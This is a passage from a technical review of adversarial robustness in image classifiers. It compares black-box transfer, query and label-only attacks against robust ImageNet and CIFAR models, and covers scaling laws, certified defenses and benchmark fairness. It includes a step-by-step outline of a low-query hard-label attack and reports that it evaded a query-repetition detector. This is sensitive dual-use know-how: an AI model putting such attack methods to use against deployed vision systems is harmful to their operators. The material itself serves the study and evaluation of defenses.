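Success rates fell much more for attacks that rely on surrogates. The table gives these rates (in %) with ordinary surrogates. MI-FGSM is the momentum attack described earlier, and TI-FGSM smooths the gradient so that the change to the image depends less on exact pixel positions.

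| Model | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM | TI-FGSM | BASES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | – | 57.77 | 43.59 | 81.08 | 89.56 |
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 1.28 | 2.26 | 2.36 | 4.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 1.68 | 2.81 | 2.83 | 3.56 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 1.34 | 2.78 | 2.35 | 3.22 |
| ViT-S | 34.76 | 0.89 | 1.69 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 1.34 |
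| Swin-B | 27.14 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 0.49 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| MixedNUTS | 25.48 | 2.03 | 1.76 | 4.77 | 2.94 |

On ResNet-50, adversarial training reduced TREMBA's success 25-fold but Square Attack's only about fivefold. Square Attack uses the target's own scores, so the target doesn't need to resemble any other network. It may succeed less often against the best models because a robust model has fewer adversarial examples within the budget, and the remaining ones are harder to find in 1,000 queries. Djilani and colleagues suggest instead that the best models' class boundaries differ from the surrogate's, but that can't be the reason because Square Attack has no surrogate.

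Apart from MixedNUTS, models that do better against AutoAttack generally do better against the black-box attacks too. The differences among the top models are tiny, however. With 5,000 images, a gap of 0.1 points between two models comes from five images at most. Size alone helps less than it does in white-box tests. Going from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-50-2 lowers AutoAttack's success by almost eight points but barely changes the success of BASES and MI-FGSM.

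A few figures differ between the study's tables. Admix, a transfer attack that blends other pictures into the image, succeeds against the undefended ResNet-50 on 77.90% of images in one table and 99.95% in another. For LGV, an attack that collects many versions of its surrogate, success against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is either 1.33% or 2.92%. These discrepancies are far smaller than the drop from undefended to robust models, so they don't change the overall picture.

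### Larger budgets, more steps and more queries

Success rates of 1% might only mean that the attacks were too weak. Djilani and colleagues checked this by raising the perturbation budget, the number of gradient steps and the number of queries. The next table shows how the perturbation budget affects success rates (in %) against two adversarially trained models.

| Attack | ResNet-50, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Swin-L, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
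|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1.68 | 3.56 | 11.24 | 0.56 | 1.25 | 3.43 |
| TI-FGSM | 2.81 | 5.62 | 17.95 | 1.14 | 2.43 | 6.84 |
| BASES | 2.83 | 5.09 | 13.76 | 1.26 | 2.18 | 4.79 |
| TREMBA | 3.56 | 9.52 | 32.67 | 1.25 | 4.02 | 16.41 |

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, BASES and TREMBA fool the undefended ResNet-50 on more than 99% of images. TREMBA also becomes a serious threat to the robust models, while most other attacks remain weak against Swin-L. Square Attack and SignFlip fool models with ordinary adversarial training on more than 20% of images. But 16/255 is four times the budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

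Extra gradient steps help much less. At 16/255, going from 10 steps to 50 raised TI-FGSM's success on ResNet-50 from 17.95% to 20.32%. On Swin-L, the same change slightly lowered the success of some attacks, such as VMI-FGSM, which fell from 5.07% to 4.64%. The drop looks like the overfitting to the surrogate described earlier.

At 16/255, doubling the queries raised TREMBA's success on Swin-L from 16.41% to 20.46%, and BASES's success from 4.79% to just 4.99%. More computation did not make either attack effective at the standard budget of 4/255. Djilani and colleagues gave TREMBA four times as many search steps, or about 16,000 queries, and it still succeeded on only 5.24% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. They also gave BASES four times as many gradient steps on its surrogates, with no improvement.

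Square Attack, by contrast, had only 1,000 queries, a fifth of what it gets inside AutoAttack, and the comparison with CIFAR-10 suggests that the limit matters. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry's team, the accuracies given earlier imply a success rate of about 39% for Square Attack with 5,000 queries and 49% for AutoAttack. Square Attack therefore succeeded roughly four fifths as often as AutoAttack on that network, but only a third as often on the ImageNet Swin-L. ImageNet's much larger images and a perturbation budget half as big could also explain the difference, but an attacker with more queries might still succeed more than 8.7% of the time.

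### Robust surrogates

The main experiment used ordinary networks as surrogates. The earlier results for TRADES and Mądry's method suggested that ordinary surrogates are a poor choice against robust targets, so Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with robust ones. For attacks that use one surrogate, they compared an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with an adversarially trained one. For BASES and TREMBA, they replaced the ordinary surrogates with the robust WideResNet-101-2 and a robust Swin-B.

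The table gives the success rates (in %) at 4/255, first for the ordinary surrogate and then for the robust one. GHOST is a transfer attack that randomly alters the surrogate's internal connections at each step, so that one network serves as many different surrogates.

| Target | GHOST | BASES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 49.36 → 17.95 | 81.08 → 17.94 | 89.56 → 67.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.13 → 14.15 | 2.36 → 11.95 | 4.06 → 10.58 |
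| ConvNeXt-L | 0.48 → 9.23 | 1.16 → 12.02 | 1.47 → 4.94 |
| MixedNUTS | 1.70 → 6.69 | 4.77 → 11.77 | 2.94 → 5.33 |
| Swin-L | 0.53 → 8.16 | 1.26 → 12.55 | 1.25 → 4.40 |

With robust surrogates, BASES succeeded ten times as often against Swin-L, and GHOST fifteen times as often. This put BASES above Square Attack's 8.7% success rate. Against the undefended network, switching to robust surrogates lowered the attacks' success rates by about 35 percentage points on average. Djilani and colleagues argue that perturbations computed on an ordinary network exploit weaknesses that adversarial training has removed from a robust target. If the surrogate is robust, the perturbations have to exploit weaknesses that remain after adversarial training, which other robust networks tend to share.

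The success of BASES on Swin-L probably doesn't depend on its use of a surrogate, Swin-B, with the same design and from the same team. It did almost as well on ConvNeXt-L, which has a different design, and on ResNet-18, which comes from a different team. Its success rates on all four robust targets were between 11.77% and 12.55%, although AutoAttack succeeds twice as often on ResNet-18 as on Swin-L. The newest models' large white-box advantage therefore disappears against BASES, but they still do better than older models against GHOST.

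The LGV attack gained almost nothing from a robust surrogate. It first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, which Djilani and colleagues found destroyed the surrogate's robustness. All ten of the resulting networks they checked had 0% robust accuracy, while ten networks altered by the GHOST attack still averaged 51.54%. The researchers recommend measuring a surrogate's robustness just before the attack.

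An attacker who doesn't know how robust the target is can compute one version of an image on an ordinary surrogate and another on a robust one, then try both. Djilani and colleagues treat this uncertainty as an obstacle because the wrong surrogate does so much worse, but it is a small obstacle for anyone who can submit two images. A defender who wants to know the risk has to test both versions too.

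Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, reach a similar recommendation by different reasoning. Nobody can test every possible surrogate, so they propose testing with some that resemble the target and some that don't. They measure resemblance with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' internal responses to the same images and gives a score from 0 to 1. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. Cox and Bunzel suggest using at least one surrogate that scores above roughly 0.55 against the target and one that scores below roughly 0.35, and preferably five or more surrogates in total.

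They also hope to replace CKA with a measure that needs only the network's architecture. But the results of Djilani and colleagues suggest that such a measure must also take training into account. Their ordinary and robust WideResNets had the same architecture, yet one was up to nineteen times as effective as the other against a robust target.

### Why the mixed model changes rank

MixedNUTS ranked second on RobustBench's ImageNet list at the time of the study. But with ordinary surrogates, all twelve transfer and hybrid attacks succeeded more often against it than against Swin-L. Seven of them also succeeded more often against it than against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is far weaker under AutoAttack. BASES was the most successful attack, with success rates of 4.77% against MixedNUTS and 2.83% against ResNet-50.

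The mixed model strongly affects how well the two kinds of test agree. For the eight other robust models, the rank correlation between AutoAttack's success and BASES's, calculated from the study's figures, is 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. Including the mixed model lowers it to 0.33.

Djilani and colleagues attribute the weakness to the standard network inside the mixture. Changes computed on ordinary surrogates transfer well to it, and its wrong prediction can then outweigh a correct but low-confidence prediction from the robust network.

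The mixed model's disadvantage depends on the surrogate, though. With robust surrogates, eight of eleven attacks succeeded less often against it than against Swin-L, and BASES succeeded 11.77% of the time against the mixed model and 12.55% against Swin-L. This is probably because changes computed on robust networks rarely fool a standard one, so the mixed model's standard network still predicts the correct class. An attacker who tries BASES with each kind of surrogate and keeps the better one would find the two models about equally robust. A surrogate group containing both kinds of network might do better against the mixed model than either kind alone, but these experiments did not test one.

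The ranking of models also depends on the perturbation budget. BASES fools the mixed model more often than ResNet-50 at 4/255 and 8/255, but less often at 16/255 (10.12% versus 13.76%). White-box tests can show the same effect. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) measured models' accuracy across a range of budgets and found only one pair of ImageNet models whose order under l-infinity attacks reverses beyond AutoAttack's usual budget.

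### Newer transfer attacks and other defenses

The ten transfer attacks in RobustBlack are a few years old, and newer ones do far better against undefended models. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much of this improvement carries over to defended models. They computed the attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, with perturbations of up to 16/255. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that each model mislabelled. HGD and NRP are trained networks that clean the image before classification, DiffPure does this with a diffusion model, and randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote.

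| Attack | Undefended VGG-16 | Adversarial training | Randomized smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plain steps | 36.5 | 39.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 40.6 | 27.4 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 41.9 | 30.5 | 47.5 | 61.3 | 22.9 |
| GRA | 84.6 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 41.3 |

The figures include images that a model gets wrong without any attack, so the comparison down each column is more informative than the first row, where the adversarially trained model looks worst or nearly worst. From the weakest attack to GRA, a newer gradient-based attack, error rises by 10 points for the adversarially trained model, 33 for DiffPure and 68 for HGD. Testing only with a plain ten-step attack would make HGD look like an excellent defense.

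These results fit quite well with those of Djilani and colleagues, who measured success rates between 10% and 18% for their ten transfer attacks on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at the same budget. If the model would make all the errors behind the 39.7% in the first row even without an attack, GRA fooled about 17% of the remaining images. The share is somewhat higher if the plain attack caused some of those errors.

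On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, attacks using ordinary surrogates can do more damage than on ImageNet. Zimmer and Karame used the Common Weakness attack, which works on ten surrogates at once and searches for changes in a broad, flat region of high loss, so that small differences between networks don't undo them. It reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained model from about 86% to about 69%, a success rate of around 20%. In the older test by Mądry's team, a simpler attack with an ordinary surrogate lowered such a model's accuracy by less than two percentage points. The success rates of around 1% on ImageNet therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of transfer attacks on robust models. They come from tests with a small perturbation budget, and most of the attacks used a single surrogate.

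*TransferBench*, a 2025 framework, tests attacks that, like BASES, combine several surrogates with a few queries to the target. It compares them with simpler attacks that send no queries while computing the image, across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some with robust targets. The query-based attacks did not keep their high success rates in the harder settings, and the queries brought little or no benefit. This matches the result Djilani and colleagues got when they doubled the queries for BASES. TREMBA's gains at 16/255 show that queries can still help an attack that uses them to search for a new change to the image instead of only reweighting its surrogates.

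### Attacks that see only labels

Label-only attacks have become dramatically cheaper against undefended models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, build on an idea shared by several recent attacks, which is to raise or lower every colour value by the same amount r and search only for the best pattern of ups and downs. Their attack works as follows:

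1. Construct a first pattern from the spatial frequencies in the image itself, which takes no queries.
2. Find out how large r must be for this pattern to change the label.
3. Divide the pattern into runs of neighbouring values that all go up or all go down.
4. Reverse some of these runs, and keep the new pattern if a smaller r is now enough.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller groups until r is within the budget.

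Keeping the runs whole matters because neighbouring values in the true gradient tend to have the same sign. If the attack reversed a block with both good and bad parts, their effects would partly cancel, and the label would give little information about either.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), these were the success rates (in %) for different query limits:

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
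|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 32.5 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| RayS | 18.0 | 91.0 | 98.0 |
| ADBA | 31.5 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 49.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

The attack now succeeds on half of the images within about 100 queries. Operators can't count on detecting it from its repetitive queries, since Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, which looks for such repetition, caught none of them. But they describe their improvement over earlier attacks as modest against an adversarially trained WideResNet-50. Better search only finds existing adversarial examples faster, so it doesn't help where a robust model has none.

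There is little evidence on how well the strongest ImageNet models withstand label-only attacks. RobustBlack includes only one such attack, SignFlip, and limits it to 1,000 queries. Attackers who can make 20,000 or more queries might do considerably better, as Boundary Attack did against the undefended CIFAR-10 network described earlier.

### What the attacks could achieve together

Djilani and colleagues report a separate success rate for each black-box attack and do not combine the results image by image. But their AutoAttack figure counts an image as fooled if any of its four attacks works, and Square Attack is one of those four. Comparing AutoAttack's 26% with Square Attack's 8.7% therefore makes black-box attackers look weaker than they are, because it compares a combined rate with the rate for a single attack.

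The separate success rates do limit what the combined rate can be. Against Swin-L, Square Attack succeeds on 8.7% of images and BASES with robust surrogates on 12.55%. Together they succeed on between 12.55% of images, if BASES succeeds on every image that Square Attack does, and about 21%, if they never succeed on the same image. That range is half to four fifths of AutoAttack's success rate. Some overlap is likely because images near a class boundary should be easiest for both attacks. But the two attacks search in very different ways, so they may also miss different images.

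With ordinary surrogates, all the attacks combined would still fool the model on fairly few images. The success rates of all twelve transfer and hybrid attacks on Swin-L add up to 9.4%, so together they can't have succeeded on more than 9.4% of images. The biggest uncertainty is about attackers who have good robust surrogates and can also query the model many times.

The same problem affects Zimmer and Karame's results on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained model has about 86% clean accuracy, which falls to 69% under the transfer attack and 68% under Square Attack with 500 queries. An attacker who used both would reduce it to 68% or less. If the attacks fooled entirely different images, the model would lose 17 points to one and 18 to the other, leaving 51%. A defender who saw only the separate figures could therefore overestimate the model's accuracy against both attacks by up to 17 points.

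## How far worst-case robustness has come and what limits it

White-box robustness matters even to an operator who keeps a model's parameters secret, because no attacker who stays within the perturbation budget can push accuracy below the true robust accuracy, whatever queries or surrogates they use.

A measured white-box score gives this assurance only to the extent that the attack was close to the best possible one, and a single attack often isn't. Croce and Hein compared the four attacks in AutoAttack across the models they tested. On the model where it did worst, the most reliable attack, APGD-DLR, left accuracy almost 12 points higher than the best of the four did. The other three were off by 59 to 89 points in their worst cases. The combined score is much better. Newer attacks have barely lowered it for ordinary adversarially trained networks, so it is a good estimate of their robust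 accuracy, but not a guarantee.

### The records under AutoAttack

The table shows successive records on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. AutoAttack came out in 2020, so the first three models were scored after they were published.

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | adversarial training with PGD | 87.14 | 44.04 |
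| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | extra photographs and a much larger network | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | better data augmentation | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images, a still larger network | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The record rose by almost 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by less than eight from 2020 to 2024. Since TRADES, most of the progress has come from more training images and larger networks, and clean accuracy has risen along with robustness.

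The highest score on ImageNet is not on the leaderboard. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous best. The team ran the test itself, but used the standard attack and a 5,000-image subset, as RobustBench does.

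Their method, AdvXL, makes training on this scale affordable by doing most of it cheaply:

1. Train for a long time on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, attacking each one with a single gradient step.
2. Train briefly on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three-step attacks.

In a trial on a smaller transformer, shrinking the images cut the first stage's computation to a quarter, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and accuracy under a 20-step attack by 2.0 points. Without the second stage, accuracy under that attack was 39.3% instead of 52.5%. Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains the network to match each attacked image to its caption. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, converts the captions into numerical form.

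MeanSparse has weaker claims to a record. Amini and colleagues reported 62.12% for it on ImageNet in 2024, well below AdvXL's result, and the BPDA attacks described earlier erased its gains on both CIFAR datasets.

The oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues reaches 50.44% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100, almost eight points above the best model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list. But RobustBench's rules exclude it because it makes random choices on every run, and a simple transfer attack has shown that its white-box score on CIFAR-10 was too high. Its robustness is also fragile, since changing each oscillator from two dimensions to four sharply reduced accuracy under attack, even though it raised clean accuracy.

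### What more scale would buy

If larger networks and more images produced most of the gains, it is natural to ask how far they can go. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to answer this with more than 230 training runs on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network, the number of generated images (5 to 100 million) and the quality of those images, using seven levels of FID, the distance between generated and real images. They then fitted the constants in the formula introduced earlier:

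loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 × (1 + F)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 × (1 + F)^0.16

accuracy under attack = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F the FID. The attack in the second formula is 40-step PGD, which leaves accuracy about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does. The first formula also predicted the results for two image generators that were not used to fit it.

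The model with 73.71% accuracy has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. At an FID of 1.65, the best in the study, the three terms of the formula's loss are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. The formula predicts 73.6% accuracy, slightly below the actual figure. Most of the loss is in the last term, which scale alone cannot reduce. The next table shows what the formula predicts for various improvements to this model.

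| Improvement | Predicted accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6 |
| Network ten times larger | 75.5 |
| Ten times as many images | 76.0 |
| Both, at a hundred times the computation | 77.8 |
| Perfect generated images (FID of zero) | 78.0 |
| Unlimited network and images, same image quality | 83.7 |
| Unlimited network and images, perfect quality | 89.8 |

Perfect images would therefore help about as much as a hundredfold increase in computation. The last row shows the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict. They estimate that getting close to it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with perfect images, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time.

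The exact height of the plateau is uncertain because it is extrapolated from networks of at most 316 million parameters to infinitely large ones. A second formula, which also fits the worst images, has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the limit to about 87%. All the networks were WideResNets trained with TRADES, so another design or training method could have a different limit. With this recipe, each further percentage point takes a great deal of compute. That conclusion is safer than the estimate of the plateau because it needs much less extrapolation.

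Scale has a different effect on models most of which had no adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks had no perturbation budget and included overlaid geometric patterns, inserted objects and changes of artistic style. Ten times as many training images lowered the average attack success rate by 3.2 points, and a network ten times larger lowered it by 13.4 points.

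By that measure, going from the smallest training set to the largest adds about as much robustness as a tenfold increase in network size. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.59), and the two effects were estimated in separate fits, so each estimate may include part of the other effect. Data quality mattered here too. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated collection, and models trained on about 155 times as many web images were almost as robust.

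These attacks apply fixed kinds of change and do not search for the worst one, so the results show how well large models classify unusual images. An attacker who optimises a small change against such a model might still succeed almost every time.

### When the attack changes the picture

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that accuracy under attack has a limit below 100% because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Under AutoAttack, their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

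The three people got about 64% of the attacked images right on average, 25 points less than on the originals. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images perfectly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labeled it correctly or one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had made the object look convincingly like something else, such as a horse like a dog, and the network and most of the people made the same mistake. The rest no longer showed a clear object. At 8/255, about 7% of the test set therefore fails the requirement that the budget be too small to change the true label.

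Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, which is probably too high. AutoAttack stops at one successful change per image. Even if that change spoiled the picture, another might fool the network and leave the picture recognisable. A fair score would need an attack that searches only among changes that preserve the object.

The human figure of 90.46% does not measure human robustness, because AutoAttack targeted the network, not the people. The three participants misread more than a tenth of the originals too, so some of their errors come from tiny, blurry photographs and not from the attack. The figure also depends on which images fooled this network. A more robust network would yield a different set, perhaps with more images that mislead people, so the close agreement with the plateau may be partly a coincidence.

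Robustness also doesn't imply that a network classifies images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). The average had to be 50%, because each choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers, but no classifier stood out as closer to people than the others.

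Seventeen other robust models provide a better test because the pictures were not designed to make them disagree. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Evidently, a model can be stable under small changes and still often disagree with people about what a picture shows.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but seldom compare it with that of an ordinary classifier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, subtracting a reference model's clean accuracy from that of each robust model. One reference is the best ordinary classifier on Papers with Code, a site that collected published results. Another is an ordinary network with the same architecture as the robust model, or the closest architecture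 with a published score.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap to the same or a similar architecture | Ten most robust: mean gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 of 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

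The gaps to the best ordinary model combine the effect of making a network robust with the effect of using an older or smaller one. The architecture comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, though only 90 of the 184 matches are exact. Using only those matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points. Bunzel also took the reference scores from other projects rather than training both versions himself, so differences in training still affect the figures. He names MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model based on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, although its score under BPDA is lower.

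How much clean accuracy a robust model gives up depends on which classifier the operator would otherwise use. The best CIFAR-10 model by Bartoldson and colleagues has 93.68% clean accuracy, which is 1.1 points below the undefended network on RobustBench and 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier, at 99.5%. If the alternative is the 99.5% classifier, and attacks reduce its accuracy to zero, the robust model is the better choice once attackers control about 7% of images, compared with the earlier figure of 1.5% for the RobustBench network.

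On CIFAR-100, the leading robust model has 75.22% clean accuracy and the best ordinary one has 96.08%, so the robust model is more accurate overall only if attackers control at least about a third of the images. These thresholds assume white-box attackers. Black-box attackers may leave an ordinary model with some accuracy, in which case they would have to control a larger share of the images for the robust model to be better.

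### What certificates can guarantee

The largest gap in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison, 54.8 points, belongs to a model that offers something the others lack, a proof of its robustness.

A certificate has to account for every permitted change. The simplest method calculates the range of values that each number in the network can take. Suppose two colour values can each vary by 1 in either direction. One feature adds them and another subtracts the second from the first, so each feature can vary by 2. If the next layer adds the two features, the method calculates that the result can vary by 4. But the second colour value cancels out, leaving twice the first, so the result can vary by only 2. Such overestimates build up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the ranges soon become too wide to rule out any label.

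Another method limits how fast the network's scores can change. If no score can change by more than L times the l2 distance between two images, and the predicted class leads every other class by m, the prediction can't change within a distance of m/(2L). With L = 1 and a lead of 0.4, that distance is 0.2. *LipShiFT* (2025) describes a certifiably robust vision transformer, which performs worse than the leading certified design, CHORD LiResNet, on every dataset. The paper also tests the transformer with AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. This is less than a third of the 0.5 budget that RobustBench uses, so scores from the two settings can't be compared.

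Either way, the designer has to train a network that suits the proof, and this limits what the network can learn. RobustBench accepts certified models, and its CIFAR-10 list marks one as verifiably robust. This model is a small five-layer network published in 2020. At 8/255, its provable accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 40 images out of 10,000. But it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and given its age, it is a poor guide to the best certified accuracy today.

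For this network, then, the proven and attacked scores are both close to its true robust accuracy. Its 32.24% is much further below the record of 73.71%, because its designers gave up accuracy to make a proof possible. The list has no provable score for the record model, so in principle a better attack could still lower its figure a long way. But the certified network would be the safer choice at this budget only if AutoAttack overstated the record model's robustness by more than 41 points.

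## Whether the resulting rankings are fair

A ranking of defenses is fair if it meets three conditions:

- Every defense faces the same data, budget and scoring rule, and an attacker with the same access.
- On every defense, the attacks come close to the best result that such an attacker could get.
- The order stays roughly the same after another reasonable choice of setup, such as a slightly larger budget or different test images.

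A common test environment puts all defenses under the same conditions almost by design, but it doesn't guarantee that the attacks test each defense equally well or that the ranking is stable. Identical conditions can even make the tests less equal in quality, because the same attack may be well suited to one defense and fail on another.

### A benchmark in which the order changes

The 2019 benchmark by Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. It included defenses that others had already broken, and it tested each model against every type of attacker, regardless of what its designers had claimed. The table gives accuracy under attack (in %) for seven of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. NES and NAttack use the model's scores and could make up to 20,000 queries. NES estimates the gradient, while NAttack learns a distribution of changes that are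 likely to fool the model. BIM takes repeated gradient steps with white-box access, and for randomized models it uses an averaged gradient.

| Model | Clean | NES | NAttack | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE (random noise in every layer) | 86.1 | 79.7 | 48.6 | 23.5 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.3 | 65.5 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| Convex (trained for provable robustness) | 66.3 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 34.3 |
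| ADP (diverse ensemble) | 94.1 | 12.1 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| JPEG compression | 80.9 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Undefended | 92.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

RSE leads by 13 points under NES, ties for second under NAttack and comes fourth under BIM. NES and NAttack need the same access and had the same query limit, so an attacker who can run one can run the other. NES therefore overstated accuracy against score-based attackers by at least 31 points for RSE, but by only 11 for TRADES. Dong and colleagues conclude that randomized defenses resist query attacks well, but their NAttack result suggests that this resistance depends a good deal on which attack is used.

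The reversals come from RSE, a randomized defense. Without it, the other six models keep the same order in all three columns, apart from ties at zero. NAttack did more damage than BIM to TRADES, Convex, ADP and JPEG, so the white-box column doesn't show the worst case. By the warning signs described earlier, this means BIM missed adversarial examples on those four models.

### The same surrogate for everyone

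Transfer attacks show more clearly how treating every defense the same way can mislead. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues used the TRADES network as the surrogate for attacking every other model, and the network with PGD adversarial training as the surrogate for attacking TRADES. They chose these robust surrogates because adversarial examples computed on the other models rarely fooled either one.

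Across four transfer attacks, the undefended network kept between 70.3% and 73.3% accuracy, and the one with PGD adversarial training kept between 70.0% and 71.3%. From these figures alone, adversarial training would seem useless against transfer attacks. Under BIM, however, the attack success rate was about 24% for the undefended network and 20% for the adversarially trained one, because the undefended network classified more images correctly before the attack.

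The undefended network did well because attacks built on a robust surrogate work poorly against an ordinary target, as Djilani and colleagues later also found on ImageNet. When Zimmer and Karame used ten ordinary surrogates at the same budget of 8/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 with default settings fell to 0% accuracy, while their adversarially trained model kept about 69%. An attacker with both kinds of surrogate would find a gap of roughly 70 points between the undefended and adversarially trained models, where Dong and colleagues measured almost none.

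As with the mixed model in the RobustBlack tests, the choice of surrogate determines how the defenses rank. A fair transfer test therefore has to use both kinds of surrogate and count a defense as fooled on an image if an attack from either kind succeeds.

### Accuracy at every budget

Dong and colleagues recommend comparing defenses by curves that show accuracy at every perturbation budget. To draw a curve, the evaluator finds the smallest budget at which the attack fools the model on each image, using binary search if the attack works only at a fixed budget. Accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose smallest budget is greater than ε.

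Suppose two models classify five images, and these are the smallest perturbation budgets, in steps of 1/255, at which an attack succeeds. A zero means the model misclassified the image before any attack.

| Model | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 20 |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, model A has 60% accuracy and model B has 40%. At 12/255, A has 0% and B still has 40%. Testing at only one budget would not show that the ranking depends on it.

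In the benchmark, the TRADES curve lies above the curve for PGD adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but below it at 0.15 (about 38/255). The larger budget is nearly five times the usual 8/255, so this reversal hardly matters to someone who cares about robustness at the usual budget. A crossing at 9/255 would matter more, because the choice between 8/255 and 9/255 is close to arbitrary.

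Curves also reveal faulty tests. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy under a competent attack can't rise as the budget grows. The early platform DEEPSEC reported that an attack on MNIST models succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. Carlini cites this as a sign of a faulty experiment.

Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of queries or gradient steps. If accuracy is still falling at the end of the curve, the attack needed more queries or steps. If the curve has levelled off, running the same attack for longer probably won't lower accuracy further, though a different attack might.

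Neither curve corrects for a weak attack. Against RSE, NES needed a median change of 0.293, almost a third of the brightness range, while NAttack needed only 0.031. A curve drawn with NES would show RSE far ahead of TRADES over a wide range of budgets.

### Average or worst case

The 2017 NIPS competition shows how much the scoring rule matters. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the final round included 107 defenses, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. Attackers could not query the defenses. The 5,000 test images resembled ImageNet's but were new and secret. For each batch of 100 images, the organizers drew a budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.

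A defense scored a point for every adversarial image that it labelled correctly:

score = correct labels ÷ (number of attacks × number of images)

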